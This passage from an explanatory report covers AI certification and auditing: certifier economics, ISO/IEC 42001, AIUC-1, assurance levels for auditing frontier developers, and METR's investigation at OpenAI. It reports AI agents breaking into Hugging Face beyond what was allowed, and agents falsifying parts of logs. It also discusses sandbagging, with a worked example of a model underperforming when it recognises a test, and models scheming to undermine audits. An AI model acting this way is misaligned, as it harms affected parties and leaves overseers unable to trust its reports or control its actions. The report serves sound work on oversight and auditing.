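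Other information is public but hard to interpret. The 2020 report on verifiable claims gives the example of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to data. A customer who reads that data is "private" may think that nobody can learn anything about them from it, but the technique only limits how well anyone can tell whether a particular person's data was included. An expert would notice the difference, but most users would not. The same problem arises when a system card reports a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. The score may mean that the model is harmless or that the testers did not try very hard, and only a specialist with details of the method can tell which.

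Selective reporting is harder to spot than false reporting because each published statement may be true. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each of 20 independent safety tests. It has only a 12% chance of passing all of them, but a developer that publishes only the passes will appear to have a perfect record.

Companies publish more about their models' abilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies in the index disclosed tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, an overlap that could make a model look better than it is. Stanford HAI also finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. Good results on abilities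 help sell a product, but reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits, as Wan and colleagues point out. Stronger liability could therefore lead companies to disclose less unless the law also requires them to report.

A reader can look for signs of selective reporting in a single developer's documents. The developer may have dropped a test that appeared in its last system card without explaining why. It may report a result without the number of attempts, or from a different version of the model than the one on sale. It may promise an assessment in its safety framework and never mention it in the system card. A developer can remove most of these doubts by publishing its list of tests in advance and then accounting for every one, including those whose details it has to keep secret.

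## Designing a certification scheme for AI

Few buyers have time to compare a developer's planned tests with its published results, but a certifier can do it for them. Certification can also protect third parties if the standard covers harm to them, but buyers then need another reason to insist on a certificate, such as a law or an insurer's terms.

### How accurate a certificate must be

In the lemons example, half of all systems are safe. Safe ones cost 80 to supply and are worth 100 to buyers, while unsafe ones cost 30 and are worth 40.

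Suppose a certifier tests every system, passing 90% of safe ones and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems, half of them safe, 45 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones pass. A certified system is therefore safe with probability 45/55, or about 82%, and buyers will pay about 89 for it. That price covers the cost of a safe system, so makers of safe systems stay in the market. The five safe systems that fail go unsold, but the scheme restores 90% of the gains from trade in safe systems.

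The result depends heavily on how many unsafe systems get through.

| Unsafe systems that pass | Chance that a certified system is safe | What buyers will pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 94 |
| 20% | 82% | 89 |
| 45% | 67% | 80 |
| 60% | 60% | 76 |
| 90% | 50% | 70 |

If more than 45% of unsafe systems pass, the price of certified systems falls below 80, makers of safe systems leave the market, and the scheme fails. With the original pass rates of 90% for safe systems and 20% for unsafe ones, it also fails if fewer than 31% of all systems are safe.

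These figures assume that certification is free and that makers pay to supply a system only after they learn the result. Charging a fee can drive away safe makers while unsafe ones still apply. Suppose it costs 9 per system to apply, pass or fail. If everyone applied, a safe maker would have a 90% chance of earning about 9, an expected gain of about 8, which is less than the fee. An unsafe maker would have a 20% chance of selling for 89 instead of 40, an expected gain of about 10, which is more than the fee. A higher fee can work better if buyers expect only safe makers to apply. Buyers would then pay 100 for a certified system, so applying would be worth 18 to a safe maker and 12 to an unsafe one, and a fee of 15 would keep the unsafe makers out.

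Persuading makers to improve is harder than keeping safe makers in business. Even with free certification and a price of 100 for certified systems, a safe maker expects to earn 18 per system, while an unsafe maker that passes 20% of the time expects 22. A maker able to choose between the two would build safe systems only if the test passed fewer than about 13% of unsafe ones.

### The certification chain

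A scheme starts with a written standard, which can apply to a product, a process, an organisation or a person. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes properties that outsiders can establish through repeated observation, such as bias, from those that only insiders can see, such as how thoroughly a company tested its system. An assessor can check for bias by testing the product. To certify that testing was thorough, the assessor has to look inside the company, so the standard should cover its processes or the organisation as a whole. Some schemes certify people, as TRECCERT does for auditors who work with the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. These certificates can quickly go out of date because AI methods change fast.

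Someone must then decide which certifiers are competent. National accreditation bodies such as UKAS often do this. A scheme's owner can do it instead, but then nobody independent of the scheme vouches for its certifiers. A government could also approve certifiers directly.

Developers can certify themselves or use a third party. Self-certification is easy to set up, but Cihon and colleagues expect it to be inaccurate because of the conflict of interest. Penalties for false claims help, though they may come too late if the first accident is a catastrophe. An outside certifier can have conflicts too, especially if the developer pays it or buys advice from it. ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers of AI management systems, bars them from giving their clients advice on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System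 (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, quotes this rule. It also quotes a requirement that certifiers have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. The cover does not extend to harm that a client's AI products cause.

Assessors can examine documents, conduct or the AI system itself. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from an accreditation body, describes the two stages of certifying a company's management system. Auditors first review the company's documents and readiness. They then use interviews, observation and samples of records to check whether staff follow the procedures and whether the procedures work. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision. The process is not a legal compliance audit, and it does not require auditors to test an AI model for dangerous abilities.

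A certificate can be pass/fail or graded. Pass/fail is easier to understand, but it gives a developer no reason to exceed the minimum. Grades reward further improvement if the tests are precise enough to separate one grade from the next. The certificate should name the model version or the part of the company it covers, so that a developer cannot use a certificate for one product to sell another.

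Management-system certificates normally last three years, during which a developer may replace its best model several times. RTAU's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from a British government unit, suggests that more detailed certificates may need to expire sooner. A certificate for one model version should therefore expire sooner than one for a company's procedures. Some certifiers have issued one-year certificates for another reason, to make sure that clients pay for the next audit. European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) requires that these certificates still show when the three-year cycle ends.

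During those three years, auditors must return at least once each calendar year, though they need not repeat the full audit. They can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint. A scheme for AI could add visits after events such as the release of a new model or a serious incident.

If a company stops meeting the requirements or refuses an audit, the certifier must suspend its certificate. IAS says most suspensions should last no more than six months. If the company has not fixed the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows what it covers. The scheme's designers also have to decide whether to publish suspensions and withdrawals, because a company loses little if its customers never find out that it lost its certificate.

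### What existing schemes test

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. ANAB, an American accreditation board, opened a programme for the standard's certifiers in January 2024, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. The first certifier that ANAB accredited was Schellman, a Florida firm (Corporate Compliance Insights, *Schellman Becomes Certification Body for ISO AI Standard*, 2024). BSI, the British standards company, gained accreditation in the Netherlands and then became the first certifier that UKAS accredited (BSI, November 2025).

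Schellman was accredited before there were international rules on what an AI auditor must know. ISO published those rules, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). They require every auditor to understand AI, and the team as a whole to be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed.

AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to an August 2026 article from the think tank CEPA. A customer choosing between these companies therefore learns little from the certificate. The certificate may be more useful for comparing small suppliers, but they may struggle to afford the consultants and auditors needed to get it.

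AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs the scheme, accredits its auditors and offers insurance. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast episode with one of AIUC's founders, lists the six areas it covers: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and societal risks. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, describes more than 50 safeguards, quarterly third-party testing and a certificate that a company must renew each year. Auditors look for failures such as data leaks, unsafe use of software tools and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

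Companies can pair AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on a supplier's general controls over its service and its customers' data. SOC 2 can show whether a supplier restricts access to its servers, but it does not cover failures specific to AI agents. Schellman offers both services.

In August, KPMG (2026) announced an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its AI platforms after more than 900 technical tests. Even if a system passed 900 independent tests of the same kind, a customer could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about 0.33%. KPMG's tests covered several kinds of failure, so they would provide weaker evidence about each one. A certificate for an agent also reveals little about how the developer of the underlying model protects its weights or uses the model internally.

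Before a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, goes on the market, the EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment to check that it meets the law's requirements. Most providers will assess their own systems, but an outside body must be involved for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028.

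In July 2026 the European standards bodies published the first standard designed to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give companies this presumption.

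| Scheme | What the assessor examines | How long it lasts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Three years, with yearly audits | Whether a given model is safe |
| SOC 2 | A supplier's general controls | The report covers a stated date or period | Failures peculiar to AI agents |
| AIUC-1 | An agent's safeguards and behaviour | One year, with quarterly tests | How the underlying model's developer trains and secures it |
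| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk system and its provider's quality controls | Until a substantial change to the system, or the expiry of any outside certificate | General-purpose models that are not part of a high-risk system |

### Two kinds of decoupling

Cihon and colleagues warn of two ways a company can hold a certificate without becoming safer. In *symbol-substance decoupling*, the certificate is inaccurate. A company might write a risk procedure for the auditors and then ignore it. In *means-ends decoupling*, the company does everything the standard requires, but the requirements do not achieve their purpose. A developer might hold every required risk meeting and still release a dangerous model because nobody at the meetings knew how to test for the danger.

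More careful audits can reduce symbol-substance decoupling. Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessments by independent experts who gather their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing. In the lemons example, these measures would lower the share of unsafe systems that pass.

Careful audits cannot fix means-ends decoupling, in which companies comply with a standard that fails to achieve its purpose. A standard may require the same measures everywhere, whether or not they suit the case. It may solve one problem and worsen another, for example by setting a performance target that systems can meet only by using much more energy. It may also be too rigid to allow better methods. For example, a rule that requires a particular dataset because it represents different groups well would prevent developers from switching to a better one. Standards that set goals and leave the method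 open avoid some of these problems, but they are harder to audit.

Evidence on ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, is fairly encouraging. Cihon and colleagues cite studies that link certification to environmental management practices, and those practices to better environmental performance. This suggests that many certified companies do more than file the paperwork. These links are correlations, however, and companies that already managed their environmental impact well may have been more likely to seek a certificate. Some studies of certification find that companies with higher revenues adopt standards more thoroughly because they can afford to.

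### When the seal attracts the wrong companies

Online trust seals had much worse results. In the 2000s, websites paid organisations such as TRUSTe for a seal meant to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software checked them for spam, spyware and other hazards. By this measure, 94.6% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of those without it, so the seal should have made visitors slightly more suspicious.

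By Edelman's test, a certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy applicants are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's certificate failed this test, because TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites in Edelman's data and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves. One report counted two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years, and TRUSTe did not require a member to make a change in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. Edelman judged past members by their later conduct and found that none of the 28 sites TRUSTe certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its full membership was by January 2006. Visitors who remembered the early members may have kept trusting the seal, which would have made it valuable to less trustworthy sites.

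TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. But a site could make those changes and still be worse than average. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things, since a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct generally. The difference between certified and uncertified sites remained after he controlled for traffic and compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

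BBBOnLine, a competing seal program, examined applicants more closely. Of the 287 sites in the data that held its seal, 99% were trustworthy, although the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. The program had a backlog of applications and eventually stopped accepting new ones. An AI scheme could face the same trade-off between careful checks and wide coverage, especially while few people are qualified to do the assessments.

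### Why a certifier may prefer to reveal little

TRUSTe earned a fee when it approved a site and nothing when it refused one. But even an honest certifier with a perfectly accurate test may earn more if the market learns less. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) shows this with a model of a monopoly certifier. In the model, sellers don't know the quality of their goods until they buy a test, and they can hide a bad result because buyers can't see who took the test.

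In the lemons example, if every seller took a perfect test, buyers would treat the lack of a disclosed result as proof that a system was unsafe and pay only 40. An untested seller, with an average cost of 55, would not sell at that price. A tested seller would earn 20 with a good result and 10 with a bad one, or 15 on average, so sellers would pay up to 15 for the test.

Now suppose the certifier charges 22.5 and only two-thirds of sellers buy the test. A third of all sellers prove that their systems are safe, a third hide bad results and a third have no result to show. Buyers cannot tell the last two groups apart, so they pay both the average value of their systems, 55. A seller with a bad result now gets 55 instead of 40, so the test is worth more. The certifier collects as much money as before but runs a third fewer tests, so it makes more profit if each test costs it anything.

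A regulator may therefore inform buyers better by requiring a less precise test. If the test reports all poor results as a single low grade, that grade harms a seller less, and the certifier profits most by selling the test to every seller. Asseyer and Weksler note that only about half of American municipal bonds have a credit rating, on a scale of around 20 steps, whereas the coarser Energy Star label covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. The comparison fits their theory, although bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways. A scheme could also publish the name of every applicant, which would stop sellers with bad results from passing as untested.

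Sellers may also prefer an inaccurate test. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) studies two competing sellers. If an accurate certificate shows that their products are equally good, they can compete only on price. Random errors make similar products look different, which weakens price competition. In laboratory experiments, sellers generally earned more under inaccurate than accurate certification, especially when their products were close in quality. AI companies that help write a standard may therefore have little reason to demand precise tests.

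### Certificates that become false

A certificate can be accurate when issued and become false without any change to the product. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that capable AI attackers will make security certificates false in this way under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027. The Act requires manufacturers to assess risks, fix flaws and sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A product may meet that last condition when assessed because nobody has found its flaws, and an AI agent may cheaply find one the next week. The manufacturer needs a new assessment only if it substantially modifies the product, so the certificate stays in force.

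Attackers already exploit software flaws quickly. Mayoral-Vilches cites data on 3,549 flaws with known exploits, in which the median time before an exploit appeared fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. These data leave out flaws that nobody exploited, so they overstate the danger from a typical flaw, but they do show that yearly audits are too slow for the flaws that matter most.

Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous certification, in which a defensive AI agent keeps attacking the product with current methods and helps to fix the flaws it finds. In controlled tests, such a defender cut the share of goals that an AI attacker achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops AI for cyber defence and would benefit if continuous certification were required. The defender is also another system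 for attackers to target, and it would itself need certification.

Any certificate for an AI model's safeguards can become wrong between tests. A model that refused every dangerous request in March may comply in April if someone publishes a new way around its safeguards. AIUC-1's quarterly tests would catch this sooner than a yearly audit, but the certificate could still be wrong for up to three months. A scheme could shorten that period by requiring a new test whenever a serious new attack becomes public, and by suspending the certificate if the developer does not complete it within a few days.

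## Auditing a frontier AI developer

Today's certificates reveal little about how a frontier developer guards its model weights or uses unreleased models. An auditor with access to non-public information can examine both. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and judge its systems and conduct against the law, industry practice and its own policies. Several of the proposal's 48 authors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI systems and would gain from wider auditing.

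### Fixing the scope

An audit starts with a decision about which risks to cover. The proposal names four categories and compares them with existing rules.

| Risk | Example | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses a model to plan a cyberattack | Partly covered | Covered |
| Unintended behaviour | An AI agent permanently deletes important files | Partly covered | Covered |
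| Information security | A thief copies the model's weights | Covered | Covered |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Not covered | Partly covered |

An auditor who checked only for compliance with the state laws would therefore miss some serious harms. Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. The comparison is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a record of past incidents may not contain any. The categories also leave out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

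### Why auditors should examine the whole company

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the risk posed by the company that built it. The developer may have a riskier system that it didn't submit, such as an internal research tool with wider permissions. It may also change the audited system a week later by adding a tool or loosening a filter.

A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still cause harm when a program links many of its actions. Strong security around a public product can also distract from weak security elsewhere. Someone who steals the model's weights can run it without the product's safeguards, and thieves have taken research from at least two frontier developers.

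Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Auditors can use hardware records to find undisclosed work, because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If a company owns 100,000 chips but can account for last month's use of only 80,000, the auditor should ask about the rest. Interviews about governance help an auditor decide how far to trust the company's documents. The auditor can ask, for example, who wrote a risk assessment and whether they were under pressure to approve a release.

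### Choosing a level of assurance

The company and the auditor next decide how much confidence the audit should provide. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without checking.

The levels require different kinds of access to the model. With *black-box* access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. *White-box* access lets the auditor examine the weights and the model's internal activity, and *grey-box* access lets the auditor examine only part of them.

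| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, and some internal documents | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, computing records, safety documents, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence, selective reporting of tests, policies that staff ignore |
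| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

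An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated and that staff followed the release procedure, but neither auditor could rule out that the company has a secret model.

Suppose a company made 200 safety decisions last year and broke its own rules in ten of them. An AAL-2 auditor who examines 20 at random has about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one violation. If the company removes the ten from its records before the auditor arrives, the chance is zero, however many decisions the auditor examines. Auditors at higher levels therefore need ways to detect missing records.

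Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier developers because auditors can already do it. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first examples. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might mean those that had a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-year if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets.

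AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for three main reasons. An auditor can't easily prove that nothing is missing, since an employee could carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The best evidence of a company's honesty is often in records it most needs to keep secret. Monitoring must also be continuous, because a company can switch off a safeguard in seconds.

Some possible solutions are simple, such as rewarding employees who report hidden projects, but others need more research. For example, a *zero-knowledge proof* would let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about the model, but this still takes too much computation to be practical at scale. In one pilot, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested a system that keeps each side's secrets from the other during an evaluation, but only with small models not in commercial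 use. According to the proposal, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. These estimates are very uncertain, but the sums are small compared with the harm at stake. In the earlier worked example, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm from an accident leaves society $335 million worse off than it would be with the best level of safety spending. A $1 million audit would be worth its fee if it had a 0.3% chance of leading that developer to spend the right amount. An audit has this effect only if customers, insurers or regulators act on its findings.

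### From access to an expiry date

Before an audit begins, a contract should state what the auditors may see, how they must protect it and who settles disputes. Auditors often need a version of the model without its safeguards, to find out what it could do if the safeguards failed. They may also need incident reports, meeting notes and time with staff. They can examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, as companies do when they inspect each other's secrets before a merger.

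If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count that against it, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could improve its result by hiding its worst records.

Auditors should choose their own tests and write down the criteria for success before they see any results. The company should promise not to look at the test questions or train on them. Auditors can plant distinctive text among the questions and check later whether a new model has learned it. They should also attack the safeguards as hard as a determined criminal would, and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use.

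The company then sees a draft and can correct factual errors or supply missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep a record of these responses and include them in the final record where appropriate, so that readers can see what the company disputed. Without a record, outsiders couldn't tell a corrected mistake from a finding that the company persuaded the auditors to drop.

The final report states the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and any recommendations. It should also list what the auditors did not examine and why. The board, senior executives and in some cases regulators receive the full version. The public gets a summary, which the auditors confirm is fair.

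Auditors should state in their report when its conclusions will no longer hold. An audit of a version released on 1 March might stop being valid if the developer connects the model to a new tool or weakens a filter. Findings also go out of date at different rates, so auditors could review governance once or twice a year, examine training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the live product continuously.

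Practice was far from this in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and their assessments were one-off and focused on models, with little about the companies.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' findings and methods. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They examined a single incident rather than auditing the company, but they faced many of the problems an auditor would.

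OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI chose the dates the report would cover. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, what fixes the company planned and how training had produced the behaviour. The report therefore helps readers understand the agents much more than it helps them judge the company.

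Within that scope, the investigators had unusually good evidence. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that voluntary incident databases usually lack this material. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. However, the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not run the main model involved, an unreleased research model. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either.

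On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them almost 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They checked for gaps by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor could use the same technique elsewhere, for example by sampling computing jobs from hardware records and looking for each one in the company's list of projects.

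From this evidence, Wijk and colleagues identified the two models behind nearly all the agents, reconstructed the main events and described how the agents cooperated. They could not run the main model, so they could not test whether it would do the same again. Agents had falsified small parts of the log in roughly 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators found no larger falsification but could not rule it out.

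The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. They produced well over 1,000 pages of output, but they missed a large amount of data in one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors but expect that others remain. They saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

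OpenAI provided about $400,000 of model usage for the work free of charge, and METR took no other payment. That sum is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, but here it covered only the computation for investigating one incident. If auditors must read this much evidence, the proposal's cost estimates may be too low.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version of the report. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The investigators also changed some emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They acknowledge that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgment in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

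The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's requirements for a thorough investigation: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR had the interviews and most of the transcripts, but it could not run the main model or search the training data. The staff interviews and incident records resembled the access AAL-2 calls for, but six days is far short of the months it requires.

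### Evaluators who work inside the company

METR's investigators had to leave and return twice as new questions arose. An embedded evaluator would avoid this by working inside the company with access similar to its staff's. American regulators already do something similar at the largest financial institutions and at nuclear plants. Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

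The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed it that September, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The table compares the conditions with METR's investigation, which ended before the letter appeared.

| Condition | What the letter asks for | METR at OpenAI |
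|---|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no reward that depends on their findings | No payment beyond free model usage, but OpenAI could redact the report |
| Several viewpoints | Companies embed more than one organisation and let evaluators publish disagreements | One team, with researchers from METR and Redwood Research |
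| Transparency | Evaluators publish their methods, access and findings, and can speak freely to the board. The redaction process has a time limit and may protect only a few critical interests | METR published the main terms, but OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| Protection from retaliation | Evaluators have protection from hostile lawsuits and keep their funding after unwelcome findings | The investigators worried about discouraging future invitations |
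| Access | Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Broad access to transcripts and staff, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |

The AI Evaluator Forum also promotes AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, which METR has begun to use. Shared terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for the evaluator that asks for the least.

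Developers have described a more limited role for outsiders. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, lists three purposes for assessments. Assessors can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests or checking its reasoning. They can test the developer's conclusions with different methods, including attacks on the safeguards. They can also add skills that the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

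Expert help of that last kind may make a model safer, but it does not give outsiders an independent opinion. When a developer writes in a system card that it "worked with external experts", it may mean only this kind of help.

The industry report acknowledges that each method has weaknesses. Repeating a test is expensive and may need a nearly identical model. A reviewer who only reads the test design will miss mistakes in how staff ran the test. Safety documents describe how a system should work, which may not be how it works under stress. The results of an attack depend on the attacker's skill.

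The two camps disagree most sharply about access. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, at times and depths that the developer chooses. The open letter asks for as much access as senior employees have. Minimum access works well when everyone knows in advance what the assessor will need, as when repeating a particular test, but it works badly in an investigation. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was incomplete, and the investigators substantially revised their report after they asked for more. An embedded evaluator could have a broad right to inspect records on the premises and a much narrower right to take copies away, which would meet part of the developers' concern about security.

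### Weak methods and models that hide their abilities

Auditors cannot measure some of what they most need to know. The Frontier Model Forum points out that no technical standards exist for testing frontier models' dangerous abilities, so assessors design their tests differently and the results are hard to compare. Standards typically take years to revise, while AI models can change greatly in months. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit standard should set fixed goals and let the methods change. This helps auditors keep up with new models, but it also makes it easier for a careless auditor to use weak tests, so someone has to review the auditors' work.

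Auditors also have few demanding rules to audit against. Many laws require a developer to have a safety policy but say little about what it must contain, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed every line of a weak policy. This is a serious limitation, because the median developer's framework scored only 18% in SaferAI's 2025 study. Auditors can reduce it by also comparing the company with the industry's best practice.

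A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call deliberate underperformance by a model *sandbagging*. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 30% of attempts but deliberately lowers its success rate to 2% whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the auditor will measure a success rate of about 5%. More tests of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in that figure without making it more accurate.

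An AAL-2 auditor would look for sandbagging by examining the model's internal activity, which is harder for a model to disguise than its answers. Auditors can also make tests resemble ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use. None of these methods is certain to succeed. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to scheme in sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. Those months have now passed, and METR's investigators could not rule out deception even by the model that was helping them. Audits that rely only on a model's answers are therefore becoming weaker evidence. Findings about locked-down computers, access controls and staff decisions depend less on the model's cooperation.

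### Security risks and too few auditors

Each outsider with access to a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 an attacker found a badly protected application that a METR researcher had built, and stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR did not notice sooner partly because its normal work also uses models heavily.

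In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive output from AI models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR believes the hackers never exploited it. METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, hired a head of security and added alerts for unusual spending.

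The two incidents show that the developers' worry is reasonable, although nobody stole a developer's secrets in either, as far as METR knows. The risk grows with the number of auditors. If each of ten organisations had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Auditors can lower the risk by working on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, and by dividing the most sensitive information among several people. They can take both precautions and still publish their conclusions.

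The shortage of qualified auditors may be harder to fix. The Frontier Model Forum says there are still few people who can both draw out a model's full abilities and understand a field such as biology. The UK government lists skills and access to information among the main challenges for the British assurance market. An audit of a whole company also needs specialists in security, hardware and governance.

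Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialist firms for parts. They also propose training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills, and accrediting auditors at several levels. The European think tank interface, in its *Position Statement*, asks the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators and governments to fund more capacity through grants and competitions. These measures will take time. If demand for audits grows faster than the supply of auditors, companies may get quick, shallow audits, so a regulator should count the available auditors before deciding how many thorough audits to expect each year.

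### Signs of a hollow audit

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, warns that badly designed assessments could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

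Companies' control over how they are evaluated is another common weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. This is slightly too strong, since British and American government institutes have also tested some models before release.

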